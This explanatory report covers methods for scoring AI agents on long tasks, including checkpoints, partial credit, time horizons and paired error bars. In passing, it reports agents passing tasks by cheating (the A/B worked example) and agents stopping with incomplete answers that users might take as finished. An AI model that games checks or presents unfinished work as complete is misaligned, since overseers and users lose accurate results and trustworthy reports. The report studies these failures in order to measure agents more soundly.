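When people compared pairs of runs on the same task, this score agreed with their preferences 73% of the time, versus 61% for a judge that gave each run a single overall mark. Its correlation with people's ratings of progress was modest (0.38), but higher than the overall mark's (0.22). When the researchers replaced the decisive evidence for an item with a wrong value, the judge still marked the item as met in about 22% of cases.

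Abstaining avoids counting missing evidence as failure, but it can leave a score based on very few items. A run with two items met and seven undecided would get 100%. Qin and colleagues therefore report, alongside the score, the share of items the judge could decide. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the judge abstained on 42% of items. In 58 of 74 pairs with one successful and one failed run, both runs got the same score.

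People reading transcripts had similar trouble. In the main human study, they rated successful runs 8.9 out of 10 for progress and failed runs 7.9. This is another reason to have programs check the end state wherever possible.

### Whether partial credit belongs in the headline

A headline score based on partial credit is most useful when hardly any agent finishes. If *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* counted only perfect scores, 10 of its 17 models would tie at zero. Kimi K2.6 solves nothing even at the 0.95 threshold, but five of its runs score between 0.75 and 0.95, which distinguishes it from a model that makes little progress. In *DeepRed*'s preliminary tests, no agent gained full control of any of the ten machines, so every agent's completion rate would have been zero.

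Partial credit can also reveal gains and losses that don't change the pass/fail verdict. Qin and colleagues compared matched runs with and without access to written procedures for the task. In 879 pairs, both runs failed. The procedures raised the checklist score by more than 0.10 in 21% of these pairs and lowered it by more than 0.10 in 19%. An engineer could use these differences to help decide which procedures to keep.

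However, many users can't use part of a result. A finance office may reject an expense claim with one wrong account code, just as it would a blank one. *OSWorld 2.0* uses full completion as its main measure, which greatly affects how capable agents appear. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks but had an average checkpoint score of 54.8%. A buyer who read the second figure as the share of work the agent can take over would greatly overestimate it.

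The two measures can also show very different gaps between the same agents. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks and had a checkpoint score of 49.5%. Opus 4.8's checkpoint score was only about a tenth higher, but it completed nearly 60% more tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the advantage of the Claude Opus models mainly to turning partial progress into finished work, which is what users notice.

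Unfinished work can be worse than none if the agent presents it as complete. In 14 runs on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, the agent stopped on its own with a score between 0.75 and 0.95. On one legal task, seven models stopped with scores of 0.80 to 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. A client would notice a blank page, but might rely on one of these answers and not discover the missing part until it caused a problem.

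The value of half-finished work depends on whether someone can take it over. A programmer can continue from a half-repaired program, but a flight booking that stops before payment has much less value. A human attacker can continue from the access an agent has gained to a machine, so in safety tests a high checkpoint score is a warning even if the agent completed no attacks. Reporting only the completion rate, which would be zero, would hide that warning.

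For most evaluations, the full-completion rate should be the main result, with the checkpoint score next to it as a measure of progress. Where almost every agent scores zero on completion, the checkpoint score can be the main result, provided the evaluator calls it progress and not success. A pass threshold such as 0.95 is a middle option, but it works as a measure of completion only if the missing 5% can't include anything essential. In the invoice task, an evaluator who gave the payment flags a weight of 5% would pass an agent that missed them and left the company to pay suppliers twice.

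## How checkpoints of rising difficulty distort comparisons between agents

A checkpoint score can be correct for every run and still mislead a reader who compares two agents. Long tasks usually get harder as they go on, so moving from three checkpoints to four may take far less extra ability than moving from four to five, even though each step adds the same number of points.

### A count gives an order but not a distance

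Suppose a task has five checkpoints that take a human expert 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 16 hours. Suppose also that each agent passes every checkpoint up to a certain length and fails every longer one.

| Agent | Reach | Checkpoints passed | Checkpoint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.9 hours | 3 | 60% |
| Q | 2.1 hours | 4 | 80% |
| R | 15 hours | 4 | 80% |

Q scores 20 points more than P with a reach only 12 minutes longer, yet it ties with R, whose reach is seven times Q's. A score of four means only that an agent's reach is between 2 and 16 hours.

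A higher score on this one task means a longer reach, but a higher average over several tasks may not. Suppose a second task has checkpoints of the same lengths. An agent with a reach of 2.1 hours on both tasks averages 80%. Another agent, with a reach of 1.9 hours on one task and 15 hours on the other, averages 70%. The second agent ranks lower even though its reach is only 12 minutes shorter on one task and almost 13 hours longer on the other.

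Adding checkpoints at 4 and 8 hours to fill the wide gap helps. P, Q and R then score 43%, 57% and 86%. Each checkpoint now takes a human twice as long as the one before, so each step up in the score represents a doubling of human time. The doublings may not be equally hard for an agent, which also matters for METR's time horizon.

Placing checkpoints closer together cannot separate agents beyond either end of the scale. Every agent with a reach under 15 minutes scores 0% (a floor effect), and every agent with a reach of 16 hours or more scores 100% (a ceiling effect). *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* would have a floor effect if only perfect scores counted, because ten models would tie at zero. An evaluator needs to test agents tied at 0% on easier checkpoints, and agents tied at 100% on harder ones, before calling them equal.

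### Equal averages, unequal completion

Real agents pass a given checkpoint in some runs and fail it in others, so how far they get varies. In the next invented example, agents A and B must pass five checkpoints in order, and a run ends at the first one it fails.

| Checkpoint | A: chance of passing once there | A: share of all runs that pass | B: chance of passing once there | B: share of all runs that pass |
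|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95.0% | 80% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 90% | 85.5% | 80% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 70% | 59.9% | 80% | 51.2% |
| 4 | 40% | 23.9% | 80% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 10% | 2.4% | 80% | 32.8% |

The expected checkpoint score is the average of the shares that pass. If $q_i$ is the chance of passing checkpoint $i$ after passing all the earlier ones, and there are $n$ checkpoints, then

$$\text{expected checkpoint score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\prod_{i=1}^{j} q_i$$

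This gives A and B nearly equal scores, 53.3% and 53.8%. But B completes the whole task in 32.8% of runs and A in only 2.4%, because A usually earns its points on the easy early checkpoints and then gets no further.

Changing the weights can put either agent ahead:

| Weights of the five checkpoints | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 69.8% | 61.6% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 36.9% | 46.0% |
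| Only the last counts | 2.4% | 32.8% |

A passed each of the first three checkpoints in a larger share of runs than B did, and B led on the last two. An evaluator who chose the weights after seeing these results could pick which agent scored higher. Publishing the share of runs that passed each checkpoint avoids this problem because readers can apply their own weights.

Published results contain reversals of this kind. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 98 milestones from the histories of seven open-source projects. A milestone is a group of related changes, such as a new feature and the changes it needs to work. The agent works through a project's milestones on a single codebase, so it must build on its own earlier code.

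Each milestone earns partial credit that combines two measures. Recall is the share of the required tests that the agent made pass. Precision is, roughly, the share of changed test results that were improvements and not breakages. The score combines them in the same way as F1. A milestone counts as resolved only if every test passes. Five of the 15 combinations of model and scaffold show how far the two measures can diverge:

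| Agent | Average score | Milestones resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenHands | 38.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| GPT 5.3-Codex in Codex CLI | 28.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT 5.3-Codex in OpenHands | 26.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI | 24.3% | 13.4% |

The top agent by score resolved fewer milestones than the other four, and Gemini 3 Pro resolved the most of all 15. For both models that appear twice, the scaffold with the higher score resolved fewer milestones. But the differences in the last column are small. Five points is about five of the 98 milestones, so chance could account for some of the reordering. The three agents with the lowest scores also had the three lowest resolve rates.

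### The product rule for finishing a task

B's completion rate of 32.8% is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times. To see why multiplication is right, follow 1,000 runs. A share $q_1$ of them passes the first checkpoint, a share $q_2$ of those passes the second, and so on to the end:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ checkpoints}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

In this form, the rule doesn't require the checkpoints to be independent, because each $q_i$ describes only the runs that got that far. It does assume that the checkpoints come in a fixed order and that every one is necessary.

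An evaluator who takes the chances from somewhere else has to make stronger assumptions. Writing $p^n$ assumes that all stages are equally hard and that earlier work has no effect on later work. Multiplying pass rates that were averaged across tasks can also give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent always passes both stages of one task and passes each stage of another half the time. Its completion rate is (100% + 25%)/2, or 62.5%. Averaging the stages first gives 75% for each, and 0.75² is about 56%. As with pass^k, the evaluator has to multiply within each task before averaging across tasks.

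The rule also explains why completion rates can exaggerate a difference in ability. Over 20 stages, an agent that passes each one 95% of the time finishes 36% of its runs, and an agent that passes each one 99% of the time finishes 82%. The 46-point gap matters to anyone who needs finished work, but it doesn't mean the second agent is more than twice as good at any single stage.

### When stages start from a clean state

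Evaluators often measure each stage separately, giving the agent a correct starting point for each. Multiplying the stages' success rates predicts how often the agent would finish if its own earlier work did no harm. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose comparing this prediction with how often the agent finishes in complete runs. They use "checkpoint" to mean a starting point, not a requirement, that specifies the files, visible history, information and budget the agent begins with.

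Their summary measure is the horizon residual, the natural logarithm of the predicted completion rate divided by the observed one:

$$\Gamma_H = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

In their example, an agent succeeds at each of four code repairs 80% of the time, so the product rule predicts that it will finish all four in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of runs. If it finishes all four in only 10% of runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, a fourfold shortfall. A 41% completion rate would be no evidence of a special weakness on long tasks, because a 20% chance of failure on each repair explains it.

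If the evaluator also records the stages within complete runs, they can split the residual into one term per stage. Suppose the terms for the four repairs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The shortfall is largest at the third repair, so that is a sensible place to investigate, but the cause may be a bad edit during the first repair that did no damage until the third.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the gap between separate and continuous work with results from Deng and colleagues. On milestones from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% when each milestone started from the correct codebase, but 21.1% when it had to build on its own code. This was the largest drop among the seven projects.

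These figures are average partial-credit scores, not completion rates, so they can't be used in the product rule. They still show that the two test designs measure very different things. Scores in the continuous setting fell mostly because agents broke existing features. As agents moved through a project, they could still write new code, so recall kept growing at a nearly steady rate, but precision levelled off as they increasingly broke what was already there.

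ChainSWE, which Peng and colleagues also cite, comes closer to isolating the cause because it counts solved bugs. Agents solved 58.9% of bugs when they started from a correct state and 36.5% when they started from the state their own earlier changes had left. Of 663 later failures when agents continued from their own changes, 318 were on bugs that the same agents solved from the correct state.

An agent's ranking can depend on which milestones a test includes, because agents slow down at different rates. In the curves Deng and colleagues fitted, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained score faster at the start of a project, but GPT 5.3-Codex slowed less and ended with the higher score. A test with only early or separate milestones could have favoured the wrong agent for long projects.

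### Estimating rare success from milestones

Safety evaluators once hoped to use the product rule to estimate successes too rare to observe. Suppose a dangerous task has two stages and an agent passes each 5% of the time, so it completes the task in 0.25% of runs. An evaluator who does 100 complete runs has a 78% chance of seeing no successes. With 100 attempts at each stage, the evaluator would expect about five successes per stage and could multiply the two rates. If each stage is half the task, this takes about as much work as 100 complete runs, and the standard error of the estimated completion rate falls from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points.

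Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this milestone method in 2024. Later that year, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested it in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* on ten tasks chosen for their strict sequence of steps. They used GPT-4o and, for easier tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each task had 100 complete runs and 100 attempts at each milestone. Attempts at later milestones could start from the agent's own successful work on the earlier ones.

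The method worked well when a complete run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone in order. The true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low because agents were reaching correct answers by routes that the milestones left out.

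Although the models are old, the error comes from the structure of the tasks, and Højmark and colleagues expected it to get worse as tasks became more complex. It would also distort comparisons, because the method underestimates agents that often find their own route more than agents that follow the expected one.

The errors in this test and in the coding studies are in opposite directions. Starting each stage from a clean state makes the prediction too high when agents damage their own later work, and prescribing milestones makes it too low when agents can recover from a mistake or take another route. An evaluator therefore can't treat the product of the stages' success rates as an upper or lower bound on the true rate.

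### Placing difficulty on a scale with the Rasch model

Educational testers have long faced the problem that one exam question may be much harder than the next. The Rasch model, the simplest member of a family of methods called item response theory, gives each agent an ability $\theta$ and each test item a difficulty $b$ on the same scale:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

An agent whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes half the time. Normally the evaluator estimates both sets of numbers from a table of passes and failures. To see what the model does to agents P, Q and R, we can set each difficulty to the natural logarithm of the checkpoint's human time $t$, and each ability to the logarithm of the agent's reach $h$. Reach now means the length at which the agent passes half the time, and the formula simplifies to

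$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{h}{h+t}$$

Q passes the 16-hour checkpoint with probability 2.1/(2.1 + 16), or 12%, and R passes it with probability 15/(15 + 16), or 48%. The expected scores of P, Q and R over all five checkpoints are 58%, 60% and 85%, compared with 60%, 80% and 80% when each agent had a fixed reach. Repeated runs would now show that P and Q are close and that R is far ahead.

The model also estimates how large these gaps are. On every checkpoint, R's odds of passing (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) are 15/2.1, or about 7.1, times Q's, and Q's are about 1.1 times P's. But if an agent reaches the test's ceiling by passing every checkpoint, no finite ability fits best, because a higher $\theta$ always fits the results slightly better.

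The model assumes that, for a given ability and difficulty, the result on one item does not affect the result on another. Sequential checkpoints break this assumption because a run that fails the first of five automatically misses the other four. The model would count this single failure as five separate pieces of evidence, so the estimates would look more certain than they are, and the later checkpoints would seem harder than they are for an agent that reaches them.

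One way to correct this distortion is to count a checkpoint only in runs that reached it. Another is to treat the whole task as a single item with several ordered levels, which some models related to the Rasch model allow.

Neither repair would let the Rasch model describe A and B with one ability number each, because the model requires the ratio of their odds of passing to be the same at every checkpoint. A's odds are almost five times B's at the first checkpoint, but B's are 36 times A's at the last. For agents like these, the evaluator also needs to report how steeply each agent's success rate falls as the work gets harder.

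### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's time horizon adds that slope and takes the difficulty of a task from the time it takes people. Measuring it starts with human experts who attempt the tasks against the clock. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set a task's length to the geometric mean of the successful attempts. They convert every agent run to a pass or a failure, with a threshold meant to represent human performance where the task has a graded score. They then fit a curve for each agent:

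$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. Tasks often come in families of similar tasks, so each task in a family of $n$ is weighted by $1/\sqrt{n}$ to stop large families from dominating.

The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate $p$. A March 2026 research note by METR (2026) states the formula:

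$$\text{horizon at } p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Which agent is ahead can depend on the success rate used to compare them. Suppose one agent has a 50% horizon of 3 hours and a slope of 0.6, and another has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 1.2. The first agent's 80% horizon is 18 minutes, and the second's is 38 minutes. The first agent sometimes manages longer work, but the second is more dependable on short work. In the original study by Kwa and colleagues, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

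The method avoids the chain of dependent checkpoints because each run gives one result for the whole task. Some dependence remains because repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar results. METR reports that GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time a human needs for a task therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for an agent.

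Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty rose by roughly the same amount per doubling over most of the range, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time horizon thus has a milder form of the problem that affects checkpoint counts, because equal ratios of human time need not be equal steps in ability.

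The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every variation. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) saw little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. METR also reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work, so the scale applies only to the kind of task that produced it.

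Finally, the method has an upper limit, because an evaluator can locate the 50% point only with tasks that the agent often fails. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks "nearly saturated", and in May it began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. That limit affected its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that METR published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. That result is informative about current models, but a task that every model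 fails can't be used to rank them.

### What pass-or-fail scoring throws away

Pass-or-fail scoring can create a ceiling even on tasks that agents could do better. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks to find out why leading agents so often tie. They sorted each benchmark's top ten agents into groups, starting a new group only when an agent was significantly worse than the current group's leader.

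On three of the benchmarks, all of which score runs as pass or fail, no two agents ranked next to each other in the top ten differed significantly. On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten scored within 3.6 points of each other and formed a single group. Every agent still failed at least a fifth of the tasks, so the scores had not reached a true ceiling.

Errors in the tests were larger than the gaps between agents. On SWE-bench Verified, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, while agents next to each other in the ranking were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Applying the stricter tests to the top 30 agents cut the leading group from 23 to five, so they did help separate the strongest agents from the rest. They also swapped 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, but so did deleting the same share of passes at random, so the order of close neighbours was mostly noise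 under either set of tests.

The other five benchmarks record a quantity for each run, such as speed or a contest score. Dong and colleagues scored these runs in three ways: as pass or fail, with partial credit up to a reference level, and with credit beyond the reference. The reference was usually a human result, such as the median contestant's. The table shows how many distinct groups the leading models fell into under each method.

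| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass or fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Credit beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimization contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster algorithms) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | Not available |

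The ALE-Bench row shows the ceiling most clearly. Five models did at least as well as the median human in 39 of the 40 contests, so pass-or-fail scoring at that level could not separate the top ten. Partial credit below the median didn't help, because these models rarely scored below it and differed only in how far above it they scored.

A single pass mark separates agents only if their ability is near it, so raising it to distinguish strong agents can leave weaker ones tied at zero. When the pass mark was the contest winner's result, the newer models split into two groups, but 89% of the older ones scored zero on every contest.

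Dong and colleagues recommend a graded score for positive quantities such as running time. If $J$ is the agent's result, $J_{\text{base}}$ a baseline and $J_{\text{ref}}$ the reference, then

$$s = \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\ln(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\ln(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds at first and an expert's version takes 25. Agents that cut the time to 50, 25 and 5 seconds score 0.5, 1 and 2.16. Pass-or-fail scoring against the expert would give them 0, 1 and 1. The score is logarithmic, so each halving of the time adds the same amount, and the limit of 3 stops one extreme result from dominating an average. A run that fails the task's correctness check scores zero.

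They also reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests measure a quantity and then discard it. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied when scored on pass or fail. On a portfolio calculation that all three passed every time, the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two, which only matched the reference solution. Each model ran each task only three times, so the differences on single tasks are better established than any overall ranking.

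### When pass or fail is still the better score

Binary scoring suits tasks where crossing the threshold matters in itself, such as getting into a protected system. A graded average can hide how often agents cross that threshold, as it did for A and B.

Many tasks also have no natural quantity to grade. In samples totalling 80 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench, Dong and colleagues found none whose test compared a measured quantity with a threshold. The evaluator could invent checkpoints for such tasks, but would then face the problems of spacing and weights again.

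Even when performance can be measured as a quantity, a binary score may separate agents better than a graded one. On MLE-bench, pass-or-fail scoring divided the agents into four groups and both graded scores divided them into three, partly because a few extreme contest results added noise. Agents there still often fell below the pass mark, so it could distinguish between them. A graded score is more useful once most of the leading agents pass.

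A human pass mark also makes results easier to interpret. The time horizon can express an agent's ability in hours of human work only because a pass means roughly the same thing for the agent as for the people who did the task. Evaluators who use binary scoring for this reason should still save the underlying measurement, so that later evaluators can re-score old runs when the pass mark stops separating agents. In the Terminal-Bench rerun, printing the measurement took one or two lines of code per task.

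## Comparing two agents: a worked example, error bars and what to report

In this hypothetical example, an evaluator wants to know which of two agents, A and B, completes more office tasks within the rules. Each agent attempts the same ten tasks five times, for 50 runs per agent.

| How the run ended | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without cheating | 24 | 23 |
| Passed by cheating | 4 | 0 |
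| Wrong answer | 12 | 15 |
| Timed out, end state fails | 5 | 7 |
| Timed out, end state passes | 1 | 3 |
| Infrastructure failure | 4 | 2 |

### Applying the rules one after another

The harness recorded 28 passes for A and 23 for B, so A starts with a ten-point lead. Each row of the next table adds one rule to those above it, except the last row, which replaces the exclusion with bounds.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Result |
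|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 28/50 = 56% | 23/50 = 46% | A leads by 10 points |
| Cheating counts as failure | 24/50 = 48% | 23/50 = 46% | A leads by 2 points |
| Timeouts graded on their end state | 25/50 = 50% | 26/50 = 52% | B leads by 2 points |
| Infrastructure failures excluded | 25/46 = 54.3% | 26/48 = 54.2% | Level |
| Infrastructure failures kept in as bounds | 50–58% | 52–56% | Either could lead |

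Other combinations of these scoring choices widen the range of results. If passes by cheating count, timeouts count as failures and infrastructure failures are excluded, A leads by 13 points (60.9% to 47.9%). An evaluator who chose the rules after seeing the runs could publish results ranging from that 13-point lead for A to a two-point lead for B.

Each rule rests partly on facts about the runs and partly on what the score is for.

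| Rule | Matter of fact | Matter of purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Whether the pass depended on a forbidden shortcut | Whether the score should measure work within the rules or success by any route |
| Timeouts | Whether the end state meets the requirements | Whether a user could use the result without the agent's confirmation |
| Infrastructure failures | Whether the equipment ended the run | Whether the score should describe the agent or the whole service, outages included |

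Better records can settle disputes about what happened, but scoring also depends on the purpose of the test. A company that buys an agent as an online service may want to count outages as failures, since its staff will have to put up with them. A researcher comparing models probably won't. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, therefore tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before they run anything.

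This comparison is about how well the agents work within the rules, so runs with cheating count as failures, and outages should not count against either agent. Suppose the evaluator replaces the six runs lost to outages. Two of A's four replacements pass, as do both of B's. The final scores are 27/50 (54%) for A and 28/50 (56%) for B.

### Why 50 runs are worth about 17

The standard error describes how far a measured score typically falls from the one that unlimited testing would give. For 50 independent runs with a pass rate near 50%, it is √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 percentage points. But runs of the same task are not independent, because an agent that passes a task once is more likely to pass it again.

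Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one run's score and $\rho$ the correlation between two runs of the same task. The total score of $m$ runs of one task has a variance of $m\sigma^2$ from the runs themselves, plus $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of runs. With $n$ independent tasks, the variance of the average over all $nm$ runs is

$$\frac{n\left[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]}{(nm)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

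The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The 50 runs carry about as much information as 50/3 ≈ 17 independent runs, and the standard error grows by a factor of √3, from 7 points to about 12.

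A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, judging by METR's results for GPT-5. Of the tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and sometimes passed the rest. For pass-or-fail scores, $\rho$ is the variance of the tasks' success rates divided by $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average success rate. If the three groups have success rates of 100%, 0% and 50%, the variance is 0.167 and $\rho$ is 0.167/0.25, or 0.67.

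That is probably a little high, because an agent with a 95% success rate on a task still has a 74% chance of passing all six of METR's runs. If the outer groups have success rates of 95% and 5%, $\rho$ falls to 0.54. But these tasks were all of similar length, and a test that mixes very easy and very hard tasks would have a higher correlation.

Other data also show that repeated runs of the same task are correlated. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, all the runs had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation on GAIA, a general-assistant test. It ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. With five runs per task, those values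 would give agent A a standard error of 10 to 14 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent. But Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a pooled formula, which conflicts with the variance breakdown later in their paper.

The error can be much larger than in this example. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance with about 45 related questions for each underlying rule. Allowing for that grouping widened the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points, and three leading models could no longer be told apart.

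### Why checkpoints barely help

Suppose each task has four checkpoints. The evaluator then has 200 verdicts per agent (20 per task) instead of 50. Even if verdicts from the same run were no more alike than verdicts from separate runs of the same task, the design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 200 verdicts would be equivalent to about 19 independent ones, compared with 17 before. The gain is usually smaller, because one early mistake can make a run fail several later checkpoints.

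Checkpoints can still make each run's score more informative, but they don't add runs or tasks. The safe procedure is to average the checkpoints into one score per run, average the runs into one score per task, and calculate the error from the task scores. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) applies the same principle to its 286 checks of coding agents' reports, calculating its interval by resampling the 72 tasks they came from. If several tasks come from one family, such as bugs in the same program, the evaluator should group them by family.

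### Comparing the agents task by task

Here are the two agents' passes out of five on each task, after review and replacement runs:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 27 |
| Agent B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| B minus A | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

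Each agent's task scores give a standard error of about 12 points, as the design effect predicted. If the agents had faced different tasks, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(12.3² + 12.2²), or 17 points. But both agents found tasks 1 and 2 easy and task 10 impossible, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared difficulty. If $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences, then

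$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{29}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 9 \text{ points}$$

Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 36 tasks to get the same precision. Pairing requires no extra runs when both agents have run the same tasks, and Miller recommends it wherever practical.

A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. With only ten tasks, the estimate of the spread is uncertain, so the multiplier rises to 2.26 (from Student's t distribution with nine degrees of freedom). *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on building games, uses the same adjustment as a check because the usual grouped standard error can be too small when there are few tasks. B's 2-point lead therefore has a 95% interval from −19 to +23 points.

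This does not show that the agents are equally good. To claim that they are, the evaluator has to choose the largest difference that would not matter and show that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero, as *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) does in its equivalence tests. The interval here would meet that standard only if a 23-point difference did not matter.

Listing the differences also shows how few tasks a conclusion depends on. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) compared two trained versions of a model on 499 tasks. One did better on 42 tasks, the other on 38, and they tied on 419.

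Published rankings often contain score gaps too small for the test to resolve. Liu and colleagues resampled their 32 program-speedup tasks to compare every pair among 16 agents, and the interval for the difference in score excluded zero for only 64 of the 120 pairs. Below the top two agents, no adjacent agents in the ranking were clearly different. These intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between runs. When the researchers ran two agents three times each, the overall scores had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points.

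### More runs or more tasks

For the same number of runs, more tasks are better. Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance of an average score into two parts, which also works for the differences between two agents:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks, $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between repeated runs of a task, and $T$ is the number of runs per task. Adding runs shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both. For agents A and B, doubling the runs per task would reduce the paired standard error from 9.2 to 7.5 points, and doubling the number of tasks instead would reduce it to 6.5.

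Repeated runs still help a lot in a paired comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when researchers compare models question by question, random variation between runs typically causes more error than the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers cut the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

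*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest true difference a test would detect 80% of the time. With ten tasks, this difference is about 3.1 paired standard errors, or 29 points here. To detect a 10-point difference, the evaluator would need about 68 tasks with five runs each.

Even when tasks are too hard to solve by guessing, results from a small sample are subject to ordinary sampling error once agents sometimes succeed. Wang accepts that difficulty can make up for a small sample for a famous open problem, where a single solution is convincing.

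All these error bars assume that the ten tasks represent a larger set of similar ones. If the evaluator cares only about these ten, as a company might if its agent will do exactly these jobs, the choice of tasks is no longer a source of error, and the standard error of A's score falls from 12 points to about 5. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, reports such an interval for one agent, from 0.305 to 0.326, and labels it as holding the task set fixed. Without that label, a reader could think the interval applies to engineering design in general. NIST's *New Report* warns that benchmark reports may conflate different notions of performance in this way.

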